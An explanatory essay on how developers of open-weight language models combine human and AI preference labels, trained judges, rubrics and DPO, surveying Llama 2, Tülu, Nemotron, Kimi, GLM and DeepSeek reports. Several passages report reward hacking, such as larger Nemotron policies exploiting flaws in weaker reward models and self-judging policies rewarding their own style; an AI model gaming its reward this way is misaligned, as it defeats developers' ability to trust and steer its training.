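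Cheap labels probably help mainly by letting developers cover more distinct instructions, with a smaller and less certain benefit from a wider range of topics. To test this directly, people and a model could label the same pairs for two equally large sets of instructions, one broad and one narrow. If the broad set helped equally with both kinds of label, its benefit would come from coverage, which human labellers could also provide at a higher price.

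## What developers of open-weight models report using

Technical reports on finished models are the main public record of how developers choose between human and AI labels at full scale. These reports are observational evidence, because a developer chooses the labeller, the algorithm, the instructions and the starting model together and rarely trains a second model to isolate the effect of one of them. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) points out that most published recipes show what a mixture of datasets adds to a model without separating each dataset's contribution.

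Final benchmark scores don't show how much human preference data contributed to a model's performance. NVIDIA used largely the same human preference data for two models in its open-weight Nemotron 3 family, Nano and Super, and compared each with an OpenAI open-weight model of roughly similar size. On the second version of Arena-Hard, *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports an average of 67.7 for Nano, compared with 48.6 for GPT-OSS 20B. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports 73.9 for Super, compared with 90.3 for GPT-OSS-120B. Nano leads by 19 points and Super trails by 16, but the models differ in too many ways to attribute either difference to NVIDIA's human labels.

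### From Llama 2 Chat to open DPO recipes

Meta's Llama 2 Chat (2023) followed the InstructGPT pattern on a larger scale. People compared answers over many rounds, and Meta kept training on the new labels. It published the model's weights but not the labels. Few organisations could copy this approach. Lambert writes that millions of dollars' worth of such data probably never reaches a final model, and that some vendors delivered what they promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

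Hugging Face and the Allen Institute used a much cheaper method for Zephyr and Tülu 2, two open models from late 2023. They ran DPO on UltraFeedback, so they didn't have to pay labellers. Lambert credits UltraFeedback with starting a "DPO revolution". He worked on Zephyr and later led the Tülu 3 report, so his account of the open projects is first-hand, but his view of the large companies is partly an outsider's.

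The Allen Institute continued to use direct preference optimization (DPO) for Tülu 3 in 2024, with GPT-4o as a labeller, and for Olmo 3 in 2025. Olmo 3 relied less on a labeller's judgement, because which answer was treated as better depended largely on which model wrote it. Lambert also lists Hugging Face's SmolLM 3 as a DPO model.

These projects show that a team can build a useful open model without buying human preference labels. Most such teams could not have afforded human labels, so their choice isn't evidence that those labels would have added nothing. Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human feedback eventually. The pattern of small projects using AI labels and large ones using human labels may reflect budgets as much as the quality of the labels.

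### NVIDIA's AI judges trained on human labels

NVIDIA combines the two kinds of feedback by training an AI judge on human labels. For Nemotron 3 Nano, it trained Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, as a generative reward model, which writes out an assessment before giving scores. The model scores each of two answers for helpfulness from 1 to 5, then rates the pair from 1 (the first is far better) to 6 (the second is far better).

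The judge itself learns by reinforcement learning, with a reward that measures how closely it matches the labels:

$$R = -10\,I - |p_1 - g_1| - |p_2 - g_2| - |p_r - g_r|$$

Here $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_r$ are the judge's two scores and its ranking, $g_1$, $g_2$ and $g_r$ are the corresponding labels, and $I$ is 1 if the judge breaks the required format and 0 otherwise. Suppose the labels are 4 and 2 for the scores and 2 for the ranking. A judge that predicts scores of 4 and 3 and a ranking of 3 is off by one on both the second score and the ranking, so its reward is −2.

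NVIDIA took its labels from HelpSteer3, from the portion of a public set of Arena votes that allows commercial use, and from a set of synthetic safety examples. People judged responses to ordinary requests, while models supplied much of the safety data. Anthropic had divided the work similarly for Constitutional AI. NVIDIA had a practical reason to do so, since HelpSteer3 leaves out potentially unsafe material and Arena votes can make a model less safe.

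Once trained, the judge compares the policy's answers during reinforcement learning. The policy writes 16 answers to each prompt, or 120 possible pairs. To save computation, NVIDIA arranges the answers in a circle and compares each one only with the next, which reduces the number of comparisons to 16. The judge scores each pair in both orders, and an answer's basic reward is its average score from its two comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) describes a related NVIDIA model that reuses Nano's data and type of judge but compares every pair, which takes more computation and gives a less noisy reward signal.

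Nano's reasoning grew rapidly longer during this training, even though the judge received only the final answers. NVIDIA responded by adding a bonus for answers and reasoning that were shorter than those in other attempts at the same prompt. Verbosity fell by 30% with no loss of accuracy. The finished model therefore reflects NVIDIA's preference for brevity as well as the labellers' preferences.

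For Nemotron 3 Super, NVIDIA added more recent human preference data and trained its judge model to follow written principles, which it used to guide Nemotron's behaviour on safety and on questions about its own identity. NVIDIA used the judge's scores throughout the main reinforcement learning stage, alongside rewards for tasks such as mathematics and code, and then ran a separate final stage using only the judge's scores.

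NVIDIA found a weakness in this arrangement with its next model. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited flaws in the reward model, particularly when it was smaller or weaker than the policy. Gao and colleagues had not seen this pattern in their much smaller policies, but NVIDIA gives no measurements to compare with theirs. The company built its next judge from Ultra itself and trained it on more data. Lambert thinks most developers don't need to train their own judge, because the leading models already get extensive training in judging. NVIDIA's experience suggests that a developer with a very capable policy may still need to.

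Ultra's chat training ran in several rounds. After each one, the team tested the model on internal chat benchmarks, looked for weaknesses and put together data to address them. The team could also give the judge new principles without retraining it. Developers have traditionally exercised this kind of control over human labellers by rewriting their guidelines.

*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (October 2026) reports two more changes. The judge now compares every answer with a fixed answer from Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, instead of with the policy's other attempts. A fixed reference answer gives all the answers a common standard, but it could become too easy to beat, as text-davinci-003's answers did on AlpacaEval. NVIDIA's algorithm reinforces answers that score above the average for their prompt, so if all 16 answers to a prompt get the same top score, the policy learns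 nothing from them.

The second change is that the reward is now the average of the judge's scores on separate criteria, whereas Ultra used a single overall judgement. This probably makes such ties rarer. Ivison and colleagues had found a small gain from a similar choice on UltraFeedback.

NVIDIA uses these rewards to train an "alignment teacher", one of several specialist models whose skills it combines into the released model through on-policy distillation. The batch sizes and step counts in the report imply that the alignment teacher assessed answers to about 27% of the prompts at this stage, more than any other specialist. Preferences have a large influence on the released model, but they reach it through a judge and then a teacher, and either can distort them.

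### Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek

*Kimi K2* (2025), a report from the Chinese company Moonshot, describes combining checkable rewards with a "self-critique rubric reward", in which the model evaluates its own outputs. *Read on Kimi-K2* (2025), a reader's notes on the report, explains that when a request has no correct answer, such as one for a story, the model compares its answers in pairs against internal rubrics. This self-judging still uses preference pairs, but the model labels them during training, so there is no fixed dataset to publish.

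*Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) extends the approach to coding, search and other agent tasks. Moonshot uses fixed rules to reward correct results where software can check them, and generative reward models to grade the rest according to "Kimi's internal value criteria". These include helpfulness, a suitable level of detail, strict instruction following and the visual quality of what the model makes. The reward models use several alternative rubrics so that the policy can't exploit the quirks of just one. It is unclear from the description how much human labels shaped these reward models. In July 2026, the company introduced a larger model in *Kimi K3* (2026), which again highlights reinforcement learning in post-training.

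Zhipu, another Chinese developer, mixes three kinds of reward for general chat. *GLM-5* (2026) lists their strengths and weaknesses:

- Fixed rules are precise, but they cover only what a rule can express.
- Outcome reward models, which are trained scorers, give consistent scores and make training efficient, but a policy can more easily exploit them.
- Generative reward models are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more.

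Lambert's rule of thumb is that AI labels are low-noise. They may be more consistent than labels from several people but still noisier than the output of a small trained scorer.

Zhipu also has experts write answers, which it uses as examples of style and quality, because training only on machine-written text made its model's writing "verbose, formulaic" and recognisably artificial. This goes against the general move towards model-written answers. If Zhipu is right, AI labellers may also favour artificial-sounding prose, and a benchmark with an AI judge could miss the problem. In its account of this step, Zhipu does not compare models trained with and without the human answers, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

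DeepSeek has moved furthest from the standard method. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the company dropped conventional reward models, which need extensive human annotation. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy model itself grades answers using rubrics. DeepSeek applies reinforcement learning to both the grading and the answering, so both improve together in one network. It then distils more than ten specialist models into the final one.

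DeepSeek reports that having the policy model judge its own answers improves performance with only "a minimal set of diverse human annotations", but gives neither the number of annotations nor the size of the improvement. The method makes good use of a strong model's reasoning. It also removes an independent check, because a policy that overrates a certain style of answer will reward itself for producing it. The human annotations may therefore be important despite being few, since the model can't influence them.

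### Have rubrics and checkable rewards displaced preference pairs?

| Model | What judges open-ended answers | Reported human contribution | Main training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat (2023) | Reward models | Preference labels from many rounds | Best-of-n and reinforcement learning |
| Zephyr, Tülu 2 (2023) | GPT-4, through UltraFeedback | None in the preference labels | DPO |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | GPT-4o | None in GPT-4o's labels | DPO |
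| Nemotron 3 Nano (2025) | Generative reward model built on Qwen3 | HelpSteer3 labels and Arena votes | Reinforcement learning |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | The same type of judge, with written principles | As for Nano, plus newer labels | Reinforcement learning |
| Kimi K2.5 (2026) | Generative reward models with rubrics | Company's own value criteria | Reinforcement learning |
| GLM-5 (2026) | Rules, trained scorers and generative reward models | Expert-written answers | Reinforcement learning, then distillation |
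| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | The policy itself, with rubrics | A "minimal set" of annotations | Reinforcement learning, then distillation |

Developers now mainly use checkable rewards for tasks where software or a reference answer can determine whether the model succeeded. Human preference labels add little when tests already show whether a program works. Nemotron 3 Super's main reinforcement learning stage covers 21 kinds of task, only one of which is chat.

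Developers still usually train on preferences for everything else, and now also use them to protect a model's general behaviour from the damage that training on narrow tasks can cause. NVIDIA's team found that training Super on one kind of task at a time caused severe losses on other benchmarks. When the team trained a specialist in instruction following and factual accuracy for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it mixed in preference training to keep the model's answers helpful and well written.

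In these reports, training the policy directly on a fixed set of preference pairs has become less common. NVIDIA uses human preference pairs to train a judge, which then makes new comparisons. Moonshot and DeepSeek rely on judges with rubrics. The change suits large developers, which have the resources to run a big judge throughout training. DPO on a downloaded dataset is still far easier for a small team, so its absence from the largest models' recipes does not mean it has stopped working.

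Human effort has partly shifted from comparing answers to creating tasks. Lambert says the other main use of human data today is writing prompts and difficult problems. Zhipu worked with annotation vendors on mathematics and science questions for GLM-5. Surge AI, a leading company in this market, sells sets of expert-built tasks, each with a way to grade the result.

### How much the reports disclose

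Lambert says that no open model has come with both its full human preference data and the method used to collect it. In a lecture, Lambert makes the slightly weaker claim that "very few" have, and names the HelpSteer datasets as the best examples.

Nemotron 3 Nano is close to an exception. NVIDIA published HelpSteer3 with a detailed account of who labelled it and how, and the Arena votes come from a public dataset. Nemotron 3 Super is further from being one, because its report describes the additional labels only as "more recently collected human preference data". The description of Nemotron 3.5 Super's alignment teacher mentions "newly collected preference data" without specifying whether people or models labelled it.

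Projects that use AI labels are generally more open with their data. UltraFeedback is public, and so are the preference datasets for Tülu 3 and Olmo 3. Anyone can inspect a label in UltraFeedback, read GPT-4's reason for it and train another model on the same pairs. As a result, so much of the experimental evidence concerns UltraFeedback that outsiders have studied AI labels closely but have hardly studied the best human labels.

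Lambert also argues that when data is private, outsiders can't check whether a company's instructions to labellers matched its published document on how the model should behave, or whether the labels changed the model as intended. Rubrics could make such checks easier, since a company can publish a list of criteria without breaking a data vendor's contract, but a phrase such as "internal value criteria" doesn't disclose what the criteria are.

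### Dependence on closed models

Zephyr, Tülu 2 and Tülu 3 all depended on OpenAI models for preference labels. Lambert describes training smaller open models on data from closed models as common practice. Anyone who wants to sell a model trained this way has to consider the provider's terms of use, such as OpenAI's for labels from GPT-4. Those terms may still apply even if the dataset's own licence is less strict.

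NVIDIA's recent reports show how a developer can avoid much of this dependence on closed models. Its first judges started from Qwen3, and the fixed opponent for Nemotron 3.5 Super is Gemma 4. For Nemotron 3 Ultra's science and mathematics data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the solutions and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b graded them. Nemotron 3.5 Super's reasoning specialist learned mathematics and science with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge. All of these models can be downloaded, so a developer can keep using the same version indefinitely, subject to its licence, whereas the provider of a closed model can change or withdraw it.

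Developers who use open-weight judges do not depend on a particular provider's service, but they still depend on other developers' preferences. If Qwen3 is biased towards a certain style, a judge built on it may be too, and NVIDIA's human labels will correct that bias only where they cover it.

The GLM-5 report describes Zhipu using closed models to help select training problems rather than to label preferences. The company wanted mathematics and science problems that its previous model rarely or never solved but that stronger models, such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, could. Separate judge models or evaluation systems then supplied the rewards during training.

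### Why companies still pay for human judgements

Lambert reports that companies across the industry see human preference data as a "substantial moat", an advantage that competitors can't easily copy, even though academic studies find that AI labels perform about as well. Lambert also reports that Arena reached a yearly revenue rate of about 100 million dollars within roughly eight months of starting to sell human comparisons of models to companies. But those customers are paying mainly for evaluation, and a company could value human judges for testing while using AI labels for training.

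A company's secrecy about its labels is also weak evidence that they were valuable, since its contract with a vendor may require it to keep them private even if they made little difference.

The simplest explanation for the spending is that human labels produce better models. The published experiments can't rule this out, because most used small models, crowdworkers and older AI labellers, while a large company can hire specialists and train them for months. To test it, a developer could have specialists and a current AI judge label the same answers from a leading model, train one copy of the model on each set of labels, and ask people who labelled neither set to compare the two copies' answers. If human labels are better, these people should prefer the copy trained on them, especially on requests where specialists know more than the AI judge.

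Another possibility is that human labels give a company finer control over its product. The company may want a tone, or a way of handling awkward requests, that no existing model produces unprompted. Lambert mentions this hypothesis, including for the newer practice of shaping a model's personality, and notes that nobody has studied it. If it is correct, models trained on human and AI labels might do equally well with ordinary users, but the one trained on human labels would follow the company's specification more closely. NVIDIA's principles and Moonshot's criteria suggest that an AI judge can also provide considerable control. A fair test would therefore give people and the AI judge the same specification and include situations it doesn't cover, where each would have to infer what the company wanted.

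Habit could also explain part of the spending on human data. A company with vendors under contract, staff to manage them and a training process built around weekly deliveries has little reason to stop, particularly if its competitors are still buying. A developer could check how much human data it needs by training several versions of a model with steadily less of it, replacing the missing labels with AI ones. If the results barely changed until almost no human labels were left, most of the spending would be unnecessary.

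DeepSeek's "minimal set" of annotations fits that outcome, but human labels could also be valuable and DeepSeek may have given up some quality to save money. Only the comparison between versions would show which is true. Such experiments are feasible on large models. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* describes training the 120-billion-parameter model separately on five of Surge AI's task datasets and comparing each version with the original under identical conditions. Training on the software engineering set raised the score on SWE-bench Pro V2, a programming benchmark, from 86.9% to 92.1%. The same design would work for preference labels, with one version trained on human labels and another on AI labels for the same pairs.
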